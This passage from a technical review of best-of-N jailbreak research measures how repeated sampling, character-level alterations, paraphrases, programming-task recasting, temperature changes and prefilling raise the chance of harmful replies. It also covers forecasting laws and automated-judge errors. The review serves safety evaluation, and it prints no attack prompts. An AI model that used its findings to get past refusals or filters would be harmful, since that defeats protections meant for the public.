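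How much the alteration matters also depends on the model. In Biroli's fitted equations, the best alterations of a typical request succeed about 60% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B but only about 7% on Gemma-2-9B, where all versions of a request succeed at similar rates. These rates are too high because the experiments used the lenient judge from the audit, but the difference between the models is large. For the first few replies, getting another reply to the same altered prompt helped about as much as trying a new alteration. After that, each further reply to the same prompt helped less.

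The type of alteration also matters. Vega and colleagues found that changing characters throughout a prompt was usually much more effective than inserting a block of random characters. Zhang and colleagues compared more distinct types on Llama-3.1-8B, making 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests at temperature 1 with no added defences.

| What the model received | Requests answered, out of 100 |
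|---|---|
| The plain request every time | 52 |
| A new paraphrase each time | 69 |
| New character changes each time | 89 |
| One fixed version, recast as a programming task | 95 |
| A programming task with a new paraphrase each time | 99 |

The character changes succeeded on 20 more requests than the paraphrases, although both supplied about the same number of different prompts, so variety was not all that mattered. The fixed programming version did better still, even though it sent the same prompt every time. About half of its individual attempts succeeded, compared with 11% for the character changes, and it typically needed only one or two attempts.

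One likely explanation is that safety training consists mostly of ordinary text, so refusals become less reliable as prompts look less like it. Random character changes would then help the attacker both by producing many different inputs and by making all of them unusual. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly. They do show that variance is only part of the explanation, because an attacker with a fixed number of attempts can gain more from choosing a better type of alteration than from random variety.

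The 52% for plain requests is much higher than the 11% that Angell and colleagues found on the same model with different requests and a different judge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some replies their judge accepted only restated the task, so the differences between the rows are more informative than any one row.

### Results for newer models

Companies have since replaced the commercial models tested in 2024, and none of the newer tests tries 10,000 altered prompts per request on a current model. The old percentages still apply to open-weight models of that period, which no company can fix remotely. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran the original character-level attack against three of these open-weight models. After only 100 attempts, it succeeded on 89% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and 62% for Gemma-2-9B.

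The first reasoning models were only somewhat more resistant. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes reported a success rate of 69.2% on OpenAI's o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with about 90% on GPT-4o-mini. In the later conference paper, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) add o1 to the models that the attack defeats.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini in several ways. When the models used more computing power for reasoning, the share of successful attempts fell towards zero in many cases, with what the researchers call important exceptions. An attacker could still have a high success rate after thousands of attempts.

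The closest evidence for recent commercial models comes from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). One of its attacks, static obfuscation, disguises a request by fixed rules and does not adapt to the model's replies. In roughly 50,000 attempts against each model, it produced 80 confirmed harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17% of attempts) and 17 from Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). A reply counted only if at least four of five judge models classified it as harmful.

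These are rates per attempt, so they can't be compared directly with the share of requests answered in the 2024 tests, but they can be used to calculate an upper limit. If an attacker drew attacks at random from the same mix, an average p of 0.17% would allow at most 16% of requests to succeed within 100 attempts, and 0.04% would allow at most 4%. Differences between requests would make the true figures lower. The 2024 models ranged from 11% to 66% after 100 altered prompts, so simple disguises probably work less well on these two models than on most of the older ones. At 10,000 attempts the limit is close to 100%, which is too high to be useful. The study covers 7,826 harmful requests, or about six obfuscation attempts for each if they were spread evenly, which is far too few to detect a request that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

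Rewording requests worked better than disguising them. In the same study, persuasive versions of the requests, sent once without any feedback, succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1, so a newer model is not necessarily harder to persuade. Most of the remaining weakness was to attacks that revise the prompt after each refusal. This suggests that, for a person with an edit button, thoughtful rewording would now work better than random typing errors.

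Anthropic reports success rates by number of attempts, but for models acting as agents, where the attacks and tasks are different. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* quotes the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5. In coding environments, attacks that adapted to the model's behaviour succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt on every target had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The slower growth suggests that some targets were much harder than others.

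VentureBeat reports how Claude Opus 4.6 responded to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The gap between one attempt and many was thus still wide in 2026. These figures don't predict how the model would treat a harmful request in a chat, because the attackers were not asking it for forbidden information.

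Current products also surround the model with separate filters. The 2024 experiments partly avoided these, because Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional filter in Google's API, as they expected an attacker would. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, whose filters it set strictly enough to also block some harmless requests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research group FAR.AI, measured the cost of defeating such systems as a whole. The group looked for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many requests, in this case for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and costs across the four models varied more than a hundredfold. The $14,000 is not directly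 comparable to the $9 it took in 2024 to get answers to half of the requests from GPT-4o, because a universal jailbreak is harder to achieve than one useful reply.

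## Predicting how risk grows with the number of attempts

Making 10,000 attempts at every test request is slow and expensive, so developers would like to make a hundred and calculate the risk at 10,000 from the results. Putting the average per-attempt probability p over all requests into the formula for N attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, can give a badly wrong answer because p differs so much between requests.

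Suppose p is 5% for one request in ten and 0.001% for the other nine, so the average is about 0.5%. The table compares this mixture with a model whose p is 0.5% for every request.

| Attempts | Success rate, mixed requests | Success rate, p = 0.5% for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 67% | 100% |

The easy tenth of the requests accounts for nearly all of the average, and a hundred attempts are enough to get answers to almost all of those requests. Growth after that comes from the other nine tenths. A short test provides little information about them, because a request with a p of 0.001% will almost always be refused 100 times in 100 attempts, just like a request with a p of zero.

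After N attempts, the requests still unanswered are mostly those with a p (the chance that a single attempt gets an answer) below about 1/N. A request with a p of 1/N has a 37% chance of still being unanswered. That chance falls to 0.005% if p is ten times higher and rises to 90% if p is ten times lower. A forecast therefore depends on how quickly the share of requests with a p below some threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered. Researchers have proposed several descriptions of this relationship, which lead to different predictions.

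### The power law and where it comes from

Hughes and colleagues found that their best-of-N results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unanswered. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left side by 10^(−b).

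Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, list the fitted constants. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a is 3.436 and b is 0.312, so ten times as many attempts roughly halves the left side of the formula. The formula gives success rates of 44% at 100 attempts and 82% at 10,000, compared with measured rates of 41% and 78%. The exponent b ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o-mini, whose resistance fell fastest as attempts increased.

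A power law is surprising here because, for a single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each request did follow an exponential curve, and that the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

They proved that an average of such exponentials becomes a power law with exponent b if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, a power law also implies that distribution. If b is 0.3, lowering the threshold for p by a factor of ten roughly halves the number of requests below it, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the number of requests still unanswered.

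For one model in the data, Llama 3 8B, the attack's success rate rose with repeated attempts faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the attack succeeding on every request within 10,000 attempts, which left no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

They suggest two reasons why the right distribution might turn up so often. Benchmark designers deliberately include tasks of varying difficulty, and researchers are more likely to pursue results that form a neat pattern. If so, the exponent partly reflects the choice of test requests, and a developer can't apply it to a different set.

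The averages are also of little use for predicting whether an attacker will get one particular answer. The attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt at a rate that depends on the p of that request. The power law describes only how many different requests would have succeeded after the same number of attempts.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. The average p is α/(α + β), and an α below 1 means that many requests have a p close to zero. Averaging over the distribution gives

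ASR@N = 1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N this simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The share of unanswered requests thus falls as a power of N, and α corresponds to the exponent b. A worked example can use α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values Feng and colleagues used in a simulation.

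| Attempts | Beta distribution (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Same average p for all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 100% |

The simplified formula gives 73% instead of 74% at 100 attempts and is practically exact after that. Beyond 100 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the number of unanswered requests to about 40% of what it was.

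To make a forecast, the researchers count how often each request succeeds in a small number of attempts n, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They then extend the curve from the success rate they measured:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates p separately for each request and applies the usual formula, had an average error of 12.04 points because it assumes that any request that failed all 100 attempts will never succeed. With random character changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.6% according to one judge. The Beta method predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

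The ranking of the attacks also changed as the number of attempts grew. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial text, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, the character changes had a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. If 74% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 6,200 attempts with an α of 0.4 but only about 790 with an α of 0.8. In one place the paper says a small α means rapidly growing risk, but its formula implies the reverse. In three tests based on 200 attempts per request, the method predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

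These forecasts are good, but they are for attacks that already worked well. In all twelve combinations, at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts. A developer would most want a forecast for a model that refused all 159 requests 100 times each, but there would then be no successes from which to estimate α.

Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success, which saves money but gives less information about a request's p than a fixed number of attempts would. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends that researchers report the result of each attempt, a measure of how different the attempts were, and what they do after an early success.

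When every request has received the same n attempts, researchers can calculate the exact success rate for any smaller number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues do this by counting how many subsets of that size among the stored attempts contain a success.

### Whether the growth turns exponential

Under a power law, some requests hold out for a very long time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong enough attack can remove this reserve of hard requests. They added optimised text to harmful requests and drew many replies from Llama and OLMo models. (They call this prompt injection, although the attacker writes the whole prompt.) Without the added text, the share of unanswered requests fell as a power law. With it, they found a further exponential term:

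1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here μ depends on the smallest p across all requests. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the added text raises p to at least 0.5% for every request, μ is about 0.005. The exponential term alone then reduces the share of unanswered requests by a factor of about 150 over 1,000 attempts.

The effect depended on both the model and the attack. The curve for Llama-3.2-3B bent away from a power law under attack, but the curve for a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. A developer who extrapolated a power law from a few hundred attempts would therefore underestimate the risk mainly for weaker models under strong attacks.

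Biroli disputes both the power law and this explanation of the crossover. In Biroli's account, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. The bell curve thins out faster at its low end than a power law does, so each tenfold reduction in p leaves a smaller fraction of requests than the last. The exponent then slowly increases with N.

Measurements on Qwen2.5-7B support this. The local exponent, the steepness of the curve at a given point, rose from 0.33 after 30 altered prompts to 0.89 after 3,000. With an exponent of 0.33, ten times as many attempts would roughly halve the share of unanswered requests; with 0.89, they would divide it by nearly eight. With a stricter judge, the exponent was lower but still rose, from 0.13 to 0.65.

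Biroli also compared the two methods' forecasts on two Qwen models, fitting parameters on up to 100 altered prompts per request and extrapolating to 10,000. The bell-curve model typically misjudged the share of unanswered requests by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, while the Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. But on the smaller model the two did equally well up to about 300 attempts, so the Beta method is adequate for the number of retries a person might make by hand.

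Biroli attributes the crossover to small test sets. Any finite set contains a hardest request. Once an attack has succeeded on all the others, the curve depends only on that request and declines exponentially. In Biroli's data, the crossover came later in larger random subsets of the 400 test requests, as this explanation predicts.

This does not refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli attacked the models with random noise instead of optimised text and says that the theory doesn't cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step. Repeating the subset test with Halder and colleagues' optimised text could settle the question. As researchers add requests, the crossover should move to higher N if it comes from the size of the test set, but stay where it is if the attack has left no request with a p near zero.

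### Editing and regenerating as two budgets

These formulas count attempts without distinguishing a new prompt from another reply to the same prompt. Biroli separates attempts into N altered prompts and M replies to each, for N × M in total. In a chat product, editing a message roughly corresponds to increasing N, and regenerating a reply to increasing M.

An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose p is 20% for half of the possible alterations of a request and zero for the other half. An attacker who makes ten attempts can divide them in several ways.

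| Altered prompts | Replies to each | Chance of at least one harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 2 | 63% |
| 2 | 5 | 56% |
| 1 | 10 | 45% |

For a fixed number of attempts, an attacker does at least as well on average by using a new random alteration each time as by reusing alterations. Getting two replies per prompt is almost as effective as getting one. Getting ten replies to a single prompt is much less effective, because half the time the attacker has picked a useless alteration and keeps retrying it.

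Biroli's theory makes this precise with an idea from physics, where a particle trapped in a valley escapes if random motion carries it over a barrier. For one altered prompt, the probability of a harmful reply is

p = e^(−A − H/T)

where T is the temperature. A is a barrier that belongs to the request and is the same for all its alterations. H is a second barrier that depends on the alteration and can be anywhere from zero upwards, with high values rarer than low ones. The best alterations have an H close to zero, so the highest p that any of them can reach is e^(−A).

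This ceiling determines how long regenerating is worthwhile. If the best alterations have a p of one in nine, an attacker who has drawn nine replies without success is probably using a worse alteration and would do better to change the prompt. In general, editing and regenerating count equally while M is well below e^A. For a typical request, e^A is about 2 on Llama-3.1-8B, 9 on Qwen2.5-7B and 15 on Gemma-2-9B.

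These three numbers depend heavily on how Biroli measured them. They come from the random-noise experiments, in which Biroli tuned the noise separately for each model and used a lenient judge. On Qwen2.5-3B, e^A was about 6 with that judge but about 110 with a stricter one, because really harmful replies are rarer than those the lenient judge counts as harmful. With random character changes, which a user could type, e^A was about 10 under the lenient judge.

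The most efficient attack also depends on how much compute or effort each action takes. A model has to process a new prompt from the beginning, but can reuse that work for further replies to the same prompt. For Qwen2.5-3B, Biroli calculates that if processing a prompt takes as much compute as generating one reply, the most efficient number of replies to draw before changing the prompt is about four. If processing takes four times as much compute as a reply, the number is about nine. For a person at a keyboard, an edit takes more effort than a click, so the same reasoning favours a few regenerations between edits.

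However, a person's edits are not random noise. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrases could change p by several orders of magnitude, and Biroli did not test paraphrases.

### What temperature does in this model

In the formula, temperature divides only H, the barrier that depends on the alteration. Lowering the temperature makes that barrier harder to cross and leaves A unchanged. Biroli tested this on Qwen2.5-3B by fitting the formula at temperature 1 and predicting the results at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than with a formula in which temperature affected both barriers.

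Lowering the temperature moderately, like setting it to 0, therefore protects much better against regenerating than against editing. For a typical request on Qwen2.5-3B, A is 1.81. If an alteration of that request has a p of 1% at temperature 1, its p falls to about 0.06% at temperature 0.5, so someone who only regenerates needs about 16 times as many attempts. But the average p over all possible alterations falls only from 4.7% to 2.8%, because most of that average comes from alterations with a small H, which temperature hardly affects. Direct measurements on 30 requests showed a similarly mild decline, from 5.6% of replies at temperature 1 to 3.1% at 0.5.

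The formula can't hold all the way down to a temperature of zero. Decoding is greedy there, so a prompt should either always work or never work, but the formula gives even the best alteration a success probability of only e^(−A).

Biroli concludes that if two models have the same typical p, the one whose p varies more across requests looks worse after a few attempts but better after thousands. This affects how a developer should spread protection across requests. In Biroli's fits, the typical request had a p of about 6% on Llama-3.1-8B and 5% on Gemma-2-9B, but about 16% of requests had a p below 1% on Llama, compared with about 1% on Gemma.

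A wide spread in how well requests are protected helps only if the well-protected requests are the dangerous ones. The success rate counts all requests equally, so a developer could improve the long-run figure by strengthening refusals on the less harmful requests in the test set.

### Judge errors over thousands of attempts

Every forecast above uses the judge's labels as data. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, which would be excellent accuracy for most purposes. On the mixture of requests from the start of this section, the judge would produce the following results.

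| Attempts | True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 67% |

After one attempt, most flags are real because they come from requests with a p of 5%. By 1,000 attempts, those requests have already succeeded, and the remaining ones have a true p of one in 100,000. For these, the judge makes about a hundred false flags for every real one.

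Missed harmful replies distort the figures much less. A judge that overlooks half of them halves p, which has the same effect as making half as many attempts. In this example, the success rate at 1,000 attempts would be 10.4% instead of 10.9%.

Biroli's blind audit of 500 replies shows that real judges err far more often than once in a thousand. The replies came from 4 million that Qwen2.5-3B generated and two automated judges labelled. Biroli counted a reply as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in partial or degraded form. The percentages exclude 37 replies that Biroli was unsure about.

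| Automated verdict | Replies in the experiment | Harmful in the audited sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 5,092 | 88% |
| Only Granite Guardian, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2% |
| Only Granite Guardian, other requests | 166,159 | 12% |
| Only HarmBench's judge | 6,118 | 73% |
| Neither flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3% |

Across these rows, weighted by the number of replies, 14% of Granite Guardian's flags were correct, compared with 79% of those from HarmBench's judge. But Granite Guardian flagged 85% of the harmful replies that at least one of the two judges caught, while HarmBench's judge flagged only 30%. Counting a reply as harmful only when both judges flag it raises the accuracy to 88% but finds only about 15% of those harmful replies.

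In the last row, only 3 of 96 audited replies were harmful, but the same rate across 3.8 million replies would mean about 119,000 harmful ones, four times as many as the two judges correctly flagged between them. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and Biroli's margin of error runs from 1% to 9%. Even at 1%, the judges would have missed more harmful replies than they found.

The estimate of p depended heavily on the judge. For a typical request, it was about 4.6% with Granite, 0.15% with HarmBench's judge and 0.05% when both had to agree. The number of requests out of 400 that never succeeded across 10,000 altered prompts was 0, 5 and 39, respectively.

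It also changed the shape of the curve. With Granite's labels, Qwen2.5-3B showed the crossover to exponential growth after about 110 attempts. With HarmBench's labels, the crossover had not appeared after 10,000. On the 20 hardest requests, which determine where the crossover happens, Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the replies, and almost none of the audited flags that Granite alone had raised were correct.

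A steady rate of false flags gives every request, even a safe one, a minimum apparent p, which looks exactly like the exponential term that Halder and colleagues describe. They used Mistral-7B as their judge. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless replies, it would produce the same μ as an attack that really raised every p to 0.5%. An audit of flagged replies to the hardest requests would show how much of the crossover is real.

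A judge's errors depend on the attack, so researchers can't correct every result by dividing it by the same known error rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two judges on 150 cases of each attack. For an attack that hides the request in nested science-fiction stories, the first judge counted no successes and the second counted 56. For the translation attack, the first counted 94 and the second counted 4.

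*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that researchers validate the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many replies, since a judge that does well on single replies may fail at that step. People can do this without reading millions of replies, because one real success is enough to confirm that a request was jailbroken. They can read each request's flagged replies until they find a real success, and concentrate on requests with very few flags.

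## Temperature settings and their removal from some APIs

An attacker who can change the temperature can change the chance of a harmful reply without altering the prompt. Huang and colleagues explored this in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) by varying only the decoding settings of open-weight models. Decoding settings control how the software picks each token. Besides temperature, they include top-P and top-K, which limits the choice to a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

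Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still choose these settings freely. Commercial APIs used to offer much of the same control, but in 2026 Anthropic and Google removed it from many of their newer models. Whether that makes the models safer depends partly on how much temperature affects refusals.

### How often refusals change with temperature

Larsen measured this in *The Instability of Safety*, using 876 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording, taken from two public benchmarks. Each of four open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, replied to every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

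Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one kind of label across the 20 replies. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed among the five replies at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
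| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

About half of the average increase comes between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so a developer who wants stable refusals gains little from lowering the temperature modestly. Varying the temperature also adds little to plain resampling. With five replies at temperature 1, the label changed on 19.4% of requests, averaged over the models. With twenty replies spread over all four temperatures, it changed on 24.9%, and part of that rise must come from drawing more replies.

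Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. If partial answers count as refusals, the label changed for 11.4% of requests instead of 24.9%.

A less stable model does not necessarily comply more often. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies, while the average across all temperatures works out at about 6%. Larsen suggests that some replies at temperature 1 may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. But Biroli found that harmful replies to altered prompts became more common on Qwen2.5-3B as the temperature rose.

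Arithmetic can explain why the trend might go either way. Lowering the temperature favours refusal if a model would comply with a request 1% of the time at temperature 1, but favours compliance if it would comply 80% of the time. In a simplified case with only two tokens, an 80% chance of compliance at temperature 1 becomes 94% at temperature 0.5. The effect on a whole benchmark therefore depends on how many requests of each kind it contains.

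Larsen's test set contains many requests that the models answered fairly readily. Requests for copyrighted text made up 112 of the 876, and the models fully complied with them 45.9% of the time, enough to account for nearly all of the full compliance in the study. The 15 requests about self-harm had the most stable outcomes of any category. The figures are therefore better evidence of how temperature affects borderline requests than of how it affects requests for help with something dangerous.

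The same caution applies to Larsen's estimate of how many attempts an attacker would need. Of 3,504 pairs of a request and a model, 454 produced full compliance at least once, and a typical pair among these would take about two attempts. But a request that succeeds once in 20 replies is estimated to have a 5% chance of success per attempt, so the method cannot identify requests that need hundreds of attempts. The estimate therefore leaves out most of the requests that a script making 10,000 attempts would eventually get answered.

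### Why temperature 0 does not always give the same reply

Greedy decoding often produces different replies to the same input, even though it involves no random draw. Larsen compared five greedy replies to each request and found that all five had identical text for 73.4% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B but only 17.6% on Qwen2.5-7B.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding the first 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

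A model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token. Hosted services also process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the chips divide and order the work. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the reply. But if the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the scores can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

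Someone running their own model can reduce this variation with stricter software settings, but a customer of a hosted service cannot control which other requests share the batch. Anthropic tells developers that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

A model usually makes the same decision about whether to help even when its wording changes, and some apparent changes of decision come from inconsistent labels by the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku running at temperature 1, gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 Qwen2.5-7B requests whose five replies were identical. If it was equally inconsistent on the other requests, that alone would account for about 50 of the 81 changes recorded for Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gave mixed labels to only one of the 643 requests with identical replies.

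An attacker who regenerates a reply at temperature 0 may get a different outcome, but mainly when the model was already close to a tie between refusing and answering. This is very unlikely to produce the one-in-a-thousand replies that resampling produces at temperature 1.

### Anthropic removes the settings

Anthropic restricted these settings in stages. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, developers could set either temperature or top-P but not both. With Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, the API returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-P or top-K to anything other than the default.

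Anthropic kept the restriction for Opus 4.8 in May, Sonnet 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. In August it removed the three settings from the message functions of its Python library, which many developers use to write requests. The changes listed in Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* do not include restoring the settings.

Anthropic gives no reason for the removal in its migration guide, which tells developers how to update their programs for newer models. It recommends guiding the model's behaviour with prompts instead, and includes the remark about temperature 0 for developers who had relied on that setting to get repeatable replies. The guide does not mention jailbreaks or resampling in connection with the change, so it does not support describing the removal as a security measure.

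The main numerical control that remains is effort, which determines how much the model thinks and writes. Unlike temperature, effort does not directly flatten or sharpen the token probabilities, but it could still affect refusals. Zaremba and colleagues found that OpenAI's early reasoning models often resisted attacks better when they used more computing power for reasoning. Those experiments did not involve Claude, but a developer who can lower the effort may still be able to change p.

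### Which models still accept them

In *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, Google "strongly" recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 for the best results. On 21 July 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google deprecated temperature, top-P and top-K, meaning that developers should stop using them.

Those two models accept requests containing the settings but ignore the values, according to Vincent Schmalbach, a developer who wrote about Google's migration guide. Later generations are due to return an error instead. If Google kept to that plan, the Gemini 4 models, which it began releasing in October, reject the settings.

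OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, according to a table that a developer compiled by testing the API and posted in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. The exception is GPT-5.2, which accepts temperature and top-P when the developer switches reasoning off. According to an error message quoted in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, GPT-5 nano supports only the default temperature of 1.

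Whether developers can change the temperature in GPT-6 probably depends on the version. According to EvoLink, a company that resells access to the models, developers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the rule for GPT-5.2 still applies, these two do not allow temperature changes, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna may allow them when reasoning is off.

| Model | What happens if a developer changes the temperature |
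|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The change takes effect |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Claude Sonnet 5 | The API returns an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The API can return an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The API ignores the change |
| GPT-5.2 | The change takes effect only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5 nano | The API returns an error |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Probably an error |

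The entry for Sonnet 4.6 relies on a November 2026 note in which Anthropic warns that text from this model may lack the company's watermark if the request changes one of the three settings. This implies that the API accepts such requests.

An intermediary can hide the restriction from developers. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, silently drops the settings from requests to Opus 4.7, so the request succeeds but the temperature doesn't change. A researcher who tested Opus 4.7 this way at four temperatures would be testing the same temperature four times, and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's refusals.

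Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, doesn't let developers change temperature or top-P on one of its hosted models. That model also returns only one reply per request, while older ones return up to five. This limit makes resampling less convenient, but a script can send the request again. Moonshot also publishes the weights of many Kimi models, and people who run their own copies can choose the settings themselves.

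### What removal changes for an attacker

An attacker who repeats a request still gets a newly sampled reply after an API removes the temperature setting, because removing the setting does not set the temperature to 0. The default is 1 on the Gemini and GPT-5 nano APIs, and it was 1 on Claude while developers could still change it. Angell and colleagues made their 10,000 attempts per request at temperature 1, and Hughes and colleagues used the same temperature in their main best-of-N experiments, so neither attack needs an unusual setting.

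How much an attacker loses when an API removes its temperature setting depends on the range it allowed before. Google Cloud lists a range of 0 to 2 for Gemini models, so removing the setting there would take away temperatures above 1. An attacker may not lose much, because replies at such high temperatures can be incoherent.

Anthropic's API accepted temperatures only from 0 to 1, so removing the setting took away only the ability to make Claude's replies less random. Lower temperatures mostly hinder an attacker who regenerates replies, but they can help one who has already found an altered prompt that works. Hughes and colleagues found that most of their successful prompts became either reliable or useless at temperature 0.

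Developers who build on these models lose a possible defence. Larsen recommends lower temperatures where safety is critical, but a company running a chat product on Opus 4.7 can no longer lower the temperature, and it can't lower top-P to exclude improbable openings either. The loss is limited, since Biroli's results suggest that a moderately lower temperature does little against an attacker who edits the prompt.

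Safety researchers who test a model with a fixed temperature of 1 also need several replies per request just to learn how it usually behaves. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single reply at temperature 0 matched the majority label of five replies for 98.7% of requests. At temperature 1, a single reply matched for 90.3% of requests, and the majority of three replies matched for 94.8%.

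## Prefilling the start of the model's answer

An attacker who writes the first words of a model's answer takes away its usual opportunity to refuse. This can raise the chance of a harmful reply far more than changing the temperature can. Prefilling mostly requires an API or a private copy of the model, though some companion apps let users rewrite a character's lines. Anthropic and Google have stopped accepting prefills on newer models.

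### How the opening affects the rest of the reply

For a request x, the per-attempt probability p of a harmful reply is

p = Σ P(s | x) × P(harmful | x, s)

where s is a possible opening and the sum covers all of them. The first factor is the chance that the model opens its reply with s. The second is the chance that a reply with that opening turns out to be harmful.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with the beginning of an answer 1% of the time. Replies that open with a refusal turn harmful 0.1% of the time, and replies that open with an answer turn harmful 60% of the time. The probability p of a harmful reply is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.7%. If an attacker supplies the beginning of an answer, p rises to 60%. In this example, safety training has made the model unlikely to start answering, but has done little to keep the reply safe once an answer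 has started.

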